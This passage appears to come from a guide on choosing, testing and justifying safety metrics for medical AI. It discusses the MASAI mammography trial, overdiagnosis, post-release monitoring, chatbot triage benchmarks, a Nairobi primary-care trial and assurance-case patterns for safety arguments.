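| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. They also had seven more false positives.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screen and either before the next one or within two years. Some were visible on the mammogram and some grew afterwards. The researchers decided in advance that the rate with AI could be at most 20% higher than without it. It was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its criterion and gives good evidence that radiologists can do far less reading without a large increase in interval cancers. It does not establish that AI reduces them, although ecancer's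 *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12% as an effect of AI.

These results depend on the radiologists as much as on the software. The radiologists were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of these women. If they had recalled everyone who scored 10, the recall rate would have been about 7% instead of 2.1%. A hospital whose staff follow the software more readily should expect more false positives.

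Radiologists were shown the scores in order to influence them, which Hernström and colleagues describe as a beneficial bias. It should make radiologists more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. The danger is that a low score leads them to overlook a cancer. Invasive lobular cancer, which is often subtle on a mammogram, was the one common type that radiologists found less often with AI, in 31 women compared with 40 without it. That difference could easily be chance, and the interval cancers suggest that reassuring radiologists with low scores did no general harm, but this kind of subgroup is worth monitoring in clinical use.

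#### Sensitivity and benefit

Most of the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% does not directly measure benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, so that both groups had 93, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity whether or not those cancers would ever have caused harm.

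Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and about 355 in the other. The groups were alike at the start, so many of the extra 65 were probably cancers that would otherwise have appeared later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have appeared is called overdiagnosis, and the woman is treated for a disease that would not have troubled her. Unlike a false positive, an overdiagnosed cancer is real, so no accuracy metric counts it as an error. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives estimates of overdiagnosis that range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

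Autier, Burrion and Grivegnée raised this objection before MASAI, in *AI for reading screening mammograms*. They argued that researchers should stop using the total number of cancers found as the main measure of screening, and instead count large or advanced cancers and interval cancers over at least two rounds, because screening is meant to prevent advanced disease.

Hernström and colleagues reply by examining the 76 extra cancers. Of these, 53 were invasive, and most of the invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The invasive cancers included ten more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Among the cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the AI group had 12 more of the highest grade, nine more of the middle grade and no more of the lowest, which is the most likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert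 panel's position paper, also interprets the extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

The reply is persuasive about the lowest-grade cancers in the ducts but less so about the invasive ones, because 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Autier and colleagues prefer to count cancers over 20 mm, whether found at screening or in the interval. There were 82 with AI and 96 without, which is encouraging, but chance could explain the difference. The next screening round would be more informative. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer cancers should turn up later in the AI group, and fewer of those should be advanced. If it mainly finds harmless ones, the group's total will stay higher and the number of advanced cancers will not fall. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical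 trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), praised the trial but noted that it had not assessed long-term outcomes.

#### When more detection brought little benefit

South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer shows that a test can detect many more cancers with little benefit to patients. *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* describes how a cheap, sensitive test became popular there. Over a decade, doctors diagnosed roughly ten times as many thyroid cancers, but deaths from the disease hardly changed. The additional patients went through treatment and anxiety for almost no gain in survival. This evidence comes from population records, not a randomised trial, so other changes over the decade could have affected deaths, but they are unlikely to have masked the effect of a tenfold rise in dangerous cancers.

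Breast screening without AI is more disputed. AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (2017) reports a study by Karsten Juhl Jørgensen's team, which found that 17 years of screening in Denmark had greatly increased the number of early tumours without measurably reducing advanced ones. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites trials and population studies in which screening cut deaths from breast cancer by 20% to 30%. Those who accept that screening reduces deaths this much have more reason to expect that the extra cancers AI detects matter.

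Developers need to decide which patients count as cases. The invented service's requirement counts every patient with the disease. If a third of them have a form that never causes symptoms, a model could reach a high sensitivity by finding all of those and missing patients who need treatment. The team should then set the minimum sensitivity for disease that needs treatment and, where the records allow it, train the model on patients' outcomes instead of on the diagnosis alone.

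### Monitoring after release

A hospital can see some changes within a day and others only after years.

| What to monitor | When the figure is available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients without a usable result | Daily | New equipment or a broken data feed |
| Share of patients flagged, by site and scanner | Daily | Different inputs, patients or software |
| Share of flags that staff act on, and how quickly | Weekly | Alert fatigue or too few appointments |
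| PPV among patients who had the follow-up test | Weeks or months | Lower prevalence or lower specificity |
| Disease diagnosed later in unflagged patients | Months or years | Lower sensitivity or a weaker downstream check |
| Advanced disease, deaths and injuries from tests | Years | Detection that brings less benefit than expected |

No single row is enough. If prevalence in the invented service fell from 2% to 0.5%, the share of patients flagged would barely change, from 11.6% to 10.4%, but PPV would fall from 15.5% to 4.3%. A hospital that tracked only the number of flags would probably miss the fall in PPV.

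#### Why missed cases are hard to count

Missed cases are harder to detect than false alarms because unflagged patients usually go home without the follow-up test that would show the error. In the invented service, only one in 442 unflagged patients has the disease. To find ten missed cases by testing unflagged patients at random, the hospital would have to biopsy about 4,400 people, and 22 of them would be seriously injured.

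The practical alternative is for staff to start from each diagnosis, however it was reached, and look up whether the model assessed that patient earlier and what risk it predicted. MASAI counted interval cancers in a similar way, using a cancer registry. The last women joined in December 2022, and the final results did not appear until 2026. A hospital without a registry will lose track of patients diagnosed elsewhere, and so will overestimate the model's sensitivity.

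Some missed cases are never diagnosed. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom neither the model nor the doctors recognised does not count as a case. Alerts can also increase the number of recorded cases, because a doctor who responds by ordering cultures and antibiotics makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. Conversely, if an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. A hospital can separate these effects by running a new model for some months before staff see its output, as the Boston hospitals did.

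Small numbers also make a decline hard to confirm. A model with a sensitivity of 98% would miss about two of the invented service's cases each quarter. It would miss four or more in about one quarter out of seven by chance alone, so a doubling in a single quarter justifies reviewing the individual cases but does not yet prove that sensitivity has fallen.

#### When to reopen the choice of metric

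Hospitals can respond to many changes without changing the metric. If a new scanner shifts the model's scores, for example, the hospital can recalibrate the model or reset the threshold, then retest the model. The hospital should reconsider the metric when the reasons for choosing it no longer hold.

The consequences of an error can change. The invented service's minimum specificity of 95.9% was based on the injuries biopsies cause. If a harmless scan replaced the biopsy, only the hospital's testing capacity would limit false alarms, and the minimum would fall to 94.9%. A new treatment that works only in early disease would make each missed case more harmful, which would raise the harm ratio.

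A change in how staff use the output matters just as much. A model accepted as a second opinion needs a new requirement if the hospital lets it replace a reader, because that reader no longer catches the cases it misses. Per-patient sensitivity no longer describes the service if the software starts sending repeated alerts. When staff respond to a smaller share of flags, false alarms are doing more harm than the team assumed. If the service finds more disease for several years while advanced disease and deaths stay level, the team should question whether raising sensitivity for that disease is worthwhile.

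The hospital and the manufacturer should agree beforehand which results will trigger a review and who can switch the model off, because evidence of poor performance may not be enough to end its use. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model.

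## Medical AI that answers in text

Unlike a flag, a written answer can be right about a patient in some ways and wrong in others. Suppose a parent describes a child's asthma attack to a chatbot. The reply correctly identifies asthma, but it recommends twice the right inhaler dose and doesn't mention going to hospital if the child struggles to speak. A two-by-two table of diagnoses would count this reply as a true positive without recording the wrong dose or the missing warning.

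Evaluators can solve part of the problem by counting actions instead of patients. Recommending a harmful action (an error of commission) then counts as a false positive, and leaving out a necessary one (an error of omission) counts as a false negative. Sensitivity becomes the share of necessary actions that the answer includes, and PPV becomes the share of recommended actions that are appropriate. Specificity has no good equivalent, because nobody can list every action that an answer rightly leaves out. These metrics also count every action equally, although some matter far more than others. An answer that includes nine of the ten necessary actions has a sensitivity of 90% whether the missing action is handing out a leaflet or calling an ambulance.

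### Under-triage and over-triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is advice to seek care less urgently than the patient's condition requires, and over-triage is advice to seek it more urgently. If the only question is whether to go to an emergency department, under-triage is a missed case and over-triage is a false alarm, so the under-triage rate among emergencies is one minus the sensitivity. With more levels of urgency, the two terms correspond less closely to missed cases and false alarms, because an answer can be wrong by one level or by three. Telling someone with a cold to see a doctor this week is over-triage, but it does much less harm than sending them to hospital.

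OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health chatbot for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each case. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions and collected 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms.

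The chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Lowering the threshold for sending people to hospital would not fix both problems. The advice tended towards the middle of the urgency scale, and a chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor in a day or two would also under-triage emergencies and over-triage non-urgent cases.

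Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the chatbot listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A test of medical knowledge might have given that answer credit. In borderline cases, the advice was also much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

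The test's format may have caused some of the errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the test on five other leading models, because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in the researchers' region. The models gave the right advice 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions, which included a forced choice between four lettered options, and 70.1% of the time with messages written as a patient might write them. Even with the patient-style messages, they were wrong about 30% of the time, so the format does not explain many of the errors.

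A later comparison of newer models found fewer errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* analysed 150 responses from each of three models to questions about breathing problems, including 50 per model about high-risk situations.

| Share of responses | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or acceptable urgency, all questions | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
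| Over-triage, all questions | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Severe under-triage, high-risk questions | 2% | 6% | 10% |

The under-triage rate is nearly twice as high among the high-risk questions as among all questions. A supplier could therefore lower its published rate by adding easy questions to the test. To prevent this, a safety requirement should count under-triage only among people who need urgent care. The two studies used different cases, so these results don't show that ChatGPT-5.5 is safer than ChatGPT Health.

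### Measuring harm separately from knowledge

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) say in *First, do NOHARM* that it is unclear whether more medical knowledge makes a language model's advice safer. Their benchmark, NOHARM, measures harm directly. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus ten reworded or altered versions of each, for 1,100 tasks.

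The researchers listed the plausible actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means omitting the action could harm the patient, and 3 or less means carrying it out could harm the patient. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. Another language model then matches each answer to the list.

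The researchers have updated the benchmark since 2025 and have now tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. In their main analysis of 20 of the models and all four tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than inaction.

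The grading may exaggerate the omissions because it often counts an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omitted actions were also counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. But the physicians had agreed unanimously that each severe omission could seriously harm the patient, and a reader cannot easily notice what an answer leaves out. The rates measure potential harm if someone followed the advice exactly, in cases chosen for their clinical significance, so they do not predict how many patients would be hurt.

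Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate actions from the model's suggestions, and they still scored below many of the models working alone. This matters when a team estimates the share of errors it expects clinicians to catch, because clinicians can also discard a model's good advice.

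*IatroBench* (2026) is a preregistered benchmark that scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 0 in several time-critical scenarios to 4 in one about harm reduction, where Claude Opus scored 1.

Other tests examine failures that a list of clinical actions would not include. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes MedGuard, a test with 1,000 expert-checked questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness, resistance to manipulation, and robustness to problems such as misspellings. A team that included Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia developed it and tested 16 language models, including commercial, open-source and specialised medical ones. All tended to do better on ordinary medical knowledge questions than on the safety questions. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the MedGuard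 questions scored higher on average than the four models they were compared with.

The models scored lowest on race equity. The researchers changed only a patient's race or ethnicity and checked whether the model's prediction of death or healthcare costs stayed the same. The average score was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. This is strong evidence of inconsistency, but the score does not show how much the predictions changed or whether the changes would have affected anyone's care.

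Correct answers can also contain dangerous advice. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of parents' questions about children's eyesight and ADHD. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other models recommended the correct course, the main measure, in 477 of 480 answers, yet eight answers had critical safety failures. Only three answers were wrong on the main measure, so at least five of those eight were correct on it.

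These benchmarks sometimes rank systems differently. In NOHARM, the clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. Researchers at NYU Langone compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 physicians' questions, and the general models did better, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The graders combined correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, so an answer could make up for being less safe by being clear and thorough. The questions also differed from NOHARM's, and either difference could explain the reversal.

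#### Newer models

New models are still being added to NOHARM's leaderboard. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) mentions results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but Phull is chief medical officer of Doximity, whose product outranked both.

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests some even newer models. It gives each model the symptoms and history of a synthetic patient and scores whether the model escalates the patients who need more than routine care. The main run had 640 serious cases and 260 benign ones. The score is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for a rule that escalates everyone with the same fixed warning.

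| Model | Score | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2 | 3.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The strongest new models miss few of these serious cases but escalate more than a quarter of the benign ones. They would probably do worse with real patients, because the developers excluded cases whose correct answer was unclear. In an audit, models gave unsafe answers to 27.0% of the excluded cases, compared with 14.8% of those kept. Cortico sells clinical software. AI models, including some in the ranking, helped write the reference answers used to check the labels.

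### A trial in Nairobi

None of these tests shows whether patients fare better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial designed to test this. The trial took place in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients without a doctor. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers a tool called AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

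AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the notes as the officer types them. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that the tool displays green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. One officer recalled that a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led to the discovery of a heart defect. Officers can ignore any alert.

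The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. A panel of Kenyan family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
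| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The trial showed that the notes clearly improved, but not that patients did better. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The direction changes because the adjustment accounts for the two groups of officers seeing very different numbers of patients at some clinics. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

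The better grades probably partly reflect better decisions. Agweyu and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, in which an almost identical tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. But the tool also prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so the notes could improve more than the care. In the trial, the rates of correct antibiotic use and of new hypertension diagnoses did not differ detectably between the groups.

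Better care may hardly change outcomes in clinics like these, because many patients recover whatever the officer does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

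The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the panel thought their decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 716. In at least 521 of those 716, the officer must have followed the advice partly or not at all. The officers therefore seem to have lost much of the tool's potential benefit, as the American physicians did. A review of red alerts cannot show how often the tool displayed green when the care was wrong, which is the more dangerous error if officers come to rely on it.

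The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, but its discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a wrong answer could do the most damage.

### Average scores and dangerous answers

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer 10,000 patient messages a year. It tests two systems on 1,000 messages, and physicians score each answer from 0 to 100. An answer that could lead to death or permanent injury scores 20 rather than 0 because the rest of it is usually sound.

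| Invented test of 1,000 answers | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 980, scoring 90 each | 998, scoring 84 each |
| Dangerous answers | 20, scoring 20 each | 2, scoring 20 each |
| Average score | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Dangerous answers expected per year | 200 | 20 |

System E has a higher average score than system F but gives ten times as many dangerous answers. E would still have the higher average if dangerous answers scored 0. They would have to score below about −243 for F to have the higher average, which is impossible on this scale. If the minimum acceptable average were 85, E would pass and F would fail.

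Weighting errors by severity helps, but the weights then act as a harm ratio. NOHARM's overall score is a version of F1 in which mild, moderate and severe errors count 1, 8 and 24, so three moderate errors count as much as one severe error. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave stable rankings. That is a sensible reason for a leaderboard, but stable rankings don't show how much worse a severe error is for a patient. They also report the rate of severe errors separately, which is more useful to a safety assessor.

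MedSafe-Dx treats one missed serious case as equal to seven needless escalations. Cortico Health Technologies based this provisional ratio on the error rates that triage services tolerate, about 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. GPT-5.6 Terra scores higher than GPT-5.2, although it misses 3.3% of serious cases compared with 2.0%. These differences could be due to chance. The score gives serious and benign cases equal weight, and under that weighting Terra avoids about eight needless escalations for each extra serious case it misses. This number depends heavily on the clinic. If only 5% of a clinic's patients were serious cases, it would be about 158.

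Average scores are still useful because they use every answer, so they can separate models with far fewer cases than a count of rare, dangerous errors can. In the study of breathing problems, the share of answers with correct or acceptable urgency differed clearly between the three models (P = 0.009). Counting severe under-triage put the models in the same order, but it occurred in two, five and eight of 150 responses, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.165). Averages also capture small omissions that add up over thousands of patients. A developer can reasonably use an average to choose between versions during development, but a hospital deciding whether to let patients use the system also needs a limit on dangerous answers.

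### A limit on severe errors

The limit can start from a hazard, as it did for the model that flags patients. Suppose 200 of the invented hospital's 10,000 messages a year come from people who need emergency care, and nobody reads the chatbot's answers before they are sent. If the hospital will accept no more than one such person a year being wrongly reassured, the limit is 1 in 200. The requirement could read:

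"When a patient's message describes a condition that needs emergency care, at least 99.5% of answers shall tell the patient to seek it immediately."

This wording counts omissions as well as bad advice, and the asthma answer that listed the warning signs and recommended waiting would fail under it. It applies only to emergencies, so easy messages cannot dilute the rate. The hospital would need further limits on other severe errors, such as a dangerous drug dose. It would also need to limit over-triage, for the same reason that the flagging model needed a minimum specificity.

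The chatbot would have to answer 598 emergency messages without a single severe error to show with 95% confidence that its rate of severe errors in emergencies is no higher than 0.5%. The calculation is the same as for minimum sensitivity. A chatbot whose true rate is 0.1% would pass about 55% of the time. At the hospital's usual mix of messages, the testers would need to collect about 29,900 messages to get 598 emergencies, so they would probably have to gather emergency cases from several hospitals.

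The 598 cases must each describe a different patient's problem. A model's results on versions of the same case tend to match, so extra versions add much less evidence than new cases. In NOHARM, the correlation between results for versions of a case was 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula for clustered data, its 1,100 tasks therefore provide only about as much evidence as 116 to 183 independent ones. If a model made no severe errors on all 1,100, that would show only that its severe error rate was below roughly 1.6% to 2.6%. Asking the chatbot the same question several times is useful for checking its consistency, but it also adds much less evidence than new cases.

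Severe errors can also cluster in a few situations. In the study that Yesil describes, all eight failures came from two groups of similar prompts. In a later stage, nine of 120 answers to prompts designed to induce risky advice failed, compared with four of the other 240. Testers should therefore add stress tests, such as a relative who plays down the symptoms or a parent who wants to change a child's medication. The failure rate in these tests does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, so testers should report it separately and set a limit for each dangerous situation they find.

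Someone also has to recognise the severe errors, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of language models because physicians cannot grade answers at scale. NOHARM's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 and 0.78 respectively). That is good enough for comparing averages, but a grader that missed one severe error in five would make a true severe-error rate of 0.6% look like 0.48%, just within the limit. Physicians should grade the acceptance test themselves, since 598 answers are few enough for them to read.

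The result applies only to the version tested. Suppliers update language models often, and an update that raises the average score could still cause dangerous answers in situations the old version handled well. The hospital should ask the supplier to notify it of each update and rerun the test on new cases before patients use the new version.

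## Writing the justification and judging it

People who did not build a model, such as a hospital's safety officer or a regulator's reviewer, have to judge it from documents. A test report gives the model's sensitivity, but usually not the reason for the minimum acceptable sensitivity or who accepted the missed cases that minimum allows. A justification gives this information in an order that lets a reader check each choice against the previous one.

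### A completed example

Suppose the manufacturer has replaced the original model in the invented service with a better one and tested it on 19,300 new patients. These test results are also invented. The limits, requirements and harm ratios are the ones derived earlier.

| Part | Entry for the invented service | Reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps a clinician decide which of 20,000 patients a year, 2% of them with the disease, need a biopsy | The figures below hold only for this task and prevalence |
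| Hazard | A patient with the disease goes home without tests because staff read the absence of a flag as an all-clear | Analysis of the pathway with clinicians |
| Limits on harm | On average, at most four such patients a year, and four serious biopsy injuries among people without the disease | The hospital's clinical safety group |
| Harm ratio | One missed case is as bad as 50 to 150 false alarms | A panel of patients and clinicians |
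| Requirement | Sensitivity of at least 98%, specificity of at least 95.9% | The limits on harm, if clinicians catch half of the misses |
| Metric for training | Log loss on unaltered data | Tends to give calibrated risks, which a harm ratio needs |
| Metric for choosing a model | Fewest false alarms at 99% sensitivity on validation data | All candidates then find the same number of cases |
| Metric for the threshold | Sensitivity on validation data, which reaches 99% at a predicted risk of 1.0% | Leaves a margin of one point above the minimum |
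| Metrics for acceptance | Lower 95% confidence limits of sensitivity and specificity | A measured value can pass by luck |
| Evidence | 383 of 386 cases found; 700 false alarms among 18,914 patients without the disease | Lower limits of 98.0% and 96.1% |
| Known gaps | Nobody has measured how many misses clinicians catch; the test included only 39 cases of the rare variant | Finding all 39 shows a sensitivity of at least about 93% for the variant |
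| Triggers for review | Five uncaught cases within 12 months; PPV below 25%; a new scanner, follow-up test or software version | Each could mean that an assumption above has failed |

At the measured rates, the model would miss about three of the 400 cases a year and raise about 725 false alarms, which would cause three or four serious injuries. At the lower confidence limits, it would miss eight cases and raise about 770 false alarms. If clinicians catch half of the missed cases, harm still stays within both limits.

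The 1.0% threshold is also within the panel's range of 50 to 150 false alarms per case, which corresponds to thresholds from 2.0% down to 0.7% if the model is calibrated. At 1.0%, the last cases found would each come with 99 false alarms. If finding enough cases had required a threshold of 0.3%, that number would have been about 330, and the manufacturer would have had to explain why it went beyond what the panel accepted.

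The least certain entry is the assumption that clinicians catch half of the model's misses. If they catch fewer, the service can exceed its own limit even with a sensitivity of 98%. More testing of the model alone would not show how many misses clinicians catch, so the justification should name the person at the hospital who will measure this and give a date.

Dates matter for the other entries too. The limits, the harm ratio and the requirement can justify the test only if the team wrote them down before seeing the results. A team that measures a sensitivity of 93% and only then finds a clinical argument for a minimum of 92% has not justified its metric.

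### An argument pattern from a retinal study

The table lists the parts of a justification but doesn't show how they support one another. Safety engineers often show this in a diagram using Goal Structuring Notation, which has boxes for claims, the context in which each claim holds, and evidence. In 2019, researchers at the University of York developed a pattern, which is a reusable diagram with blanks to fill in, by examining a published study of retinal diagnosis.

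The 2018 study by De Fauw and colleagues came from Google DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Their model reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. They found that, after training on 14,884 scans, it matched or exceeded experts at these recommendations. Most readers would take this as an argument that the model is good enough to use, but the argument depends on three assumptions.

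One assumption is that a model that matches these experts is safe enough. An assessor would ask how many patients the experts refer too late, and whether the model's errors are as serious as theirs. Two readers with the same error rate can cause very different amounts of harm if one sends a routine patient to the urgent clinic and the other sends an urgent patient to the routine clinic.

The comparison also has to resemble the setting where the model will be used. De Fauw and colleagues used stored scans of patients who had already reached a specialist hospital. High-street opticians see many more healthy eyes and milder disease, so an assessor would want results from opticians before accepting the model for use there.

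Finally, the data have to cover the patients and equipment that the model will be used with. De Fauw and colleagues tested their model on scans from a second make of scanner, and it got nearly half of the referral recommendations wrong until they retrained the part that maps the tissues in the scan. The assessor should therefore ask which scanners each hospital owns and what happens when it buys another.

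Picardi and Habli, in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, describe building an assurance case (here, much the same as a safety case) for a retinal system of this kind. They wanted a template that made developers explain the clinical context "rather than merely focusing on meeting or exceeding performance measures".

#### The revised pattern

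A year later, the York group changed the main claim. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, gives a pattern in which the developer claims that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating context. Performance is now evidence for that claim, and a high score supports it only if the score relates to one of those requirements.

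The developer must then give a short argument for trusting each item that the claim relies on: the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the test results. The developer shows that the requirements are complete, unambiguous and faithful to the intent of the wider system's requirements, and that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In one example, the training data for a scan-reading component for UK hospitals must include scans from all four models of MRI machine used there.

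The argument about the model contains two separate claims, that the model satisfies its performance metrics and that those metrics are appropriate for the requirement. A developer can prove the first claim without establishing the second. For example, the rule that flags nobody would pass the invented service's accuracy requirement, but accuracy is not an appropriate metric for a requirement about missed patients.

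Picardi and colleagues also want a separate team to hold test data that the developers do not see until they have finished the model. That team deliberately looks for rare and difficult cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a test full of hard cases underestimates how well the model will do on ordinary patients, which makes it harder to show that the model meets a minimum sensitivity. The invented service would need a representative test set for the 98% and a difficult one for the list of known gaps.

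Developers should log each change to the training process and the reason for it. This log is one of the most useful documents for an assessor because it can show how many versions failed before one passed.

The argument about the model is only part of the safety case. The pattern also includes higher-level claims about how the hospital integrates the model, monitors it and manages updates. In the invented service, the assumption that clinicians catch half of the model's misses belongs to integration, so a safety case that covered only the model would omit the number that the model's requirement depends on.

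The pattern makes it harder to omit an argument about the metric, but a diagram with every box filled in can still be wrong, so a person who understands the disease has to judge the argument.

### Testing "as good as clinicians"

Clinicians' performance, the benchmark in the retinal study, is a popular choice because clinicians are the alternative patients would otherwise get. The comparison needs no harm ratio if the model is at least as good on both kinds of error. It also helps prevent hospitals from rejecting a model that is imperfect but better than current care. In the earlier example of automation bias, clinicians working alone missed 80 of the invented service's 400 cases a year, 20 times the limit of four. A hospital that rejected every model below 98% would keep missing 80 cases a year, so the justification should state the current number of misses beside the limit.

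"As good as clinicians" is much weaker as an acceptance criterion. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, point out that performance varies between clinicians, over time for the same clinician, and with the patient's other illnesses, and that clinicians may disagree about the best treatment. The criterion therefore has no fixed value until someone specifies which clinicians, working under what conditions and with what information. Clinicians who read scans in a study without the patient's history may do worse than they would at work.

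Averaging the clinicians introduces a subtler error, because a model can beat the average without being better than any of them. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled but use different thresholds for calling a case positive. One has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%, and the other has the reverse, so their average is 85% on both. A model with the same skill has an ROC curve that passes through both doctors' results. If the curve has the usual bowed shape (the one that results when scores for patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width), the model can reach about 88% on both metrics, three points above the average doctor on each.

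In a small study, a model can appear equal to clinicians even if it is worse. If a model and a group of clinicians each find 119 of 149 cases, both have a sensitivity of 80%. But if their errors are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about nine points in each direction, so the model could be missing about 36 more of the 400 cases a year than the clinicians do. To show equality, a manufacturer has to state beforehand how much worse the model may be, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers, and justify that margin by what it would mean for patients.

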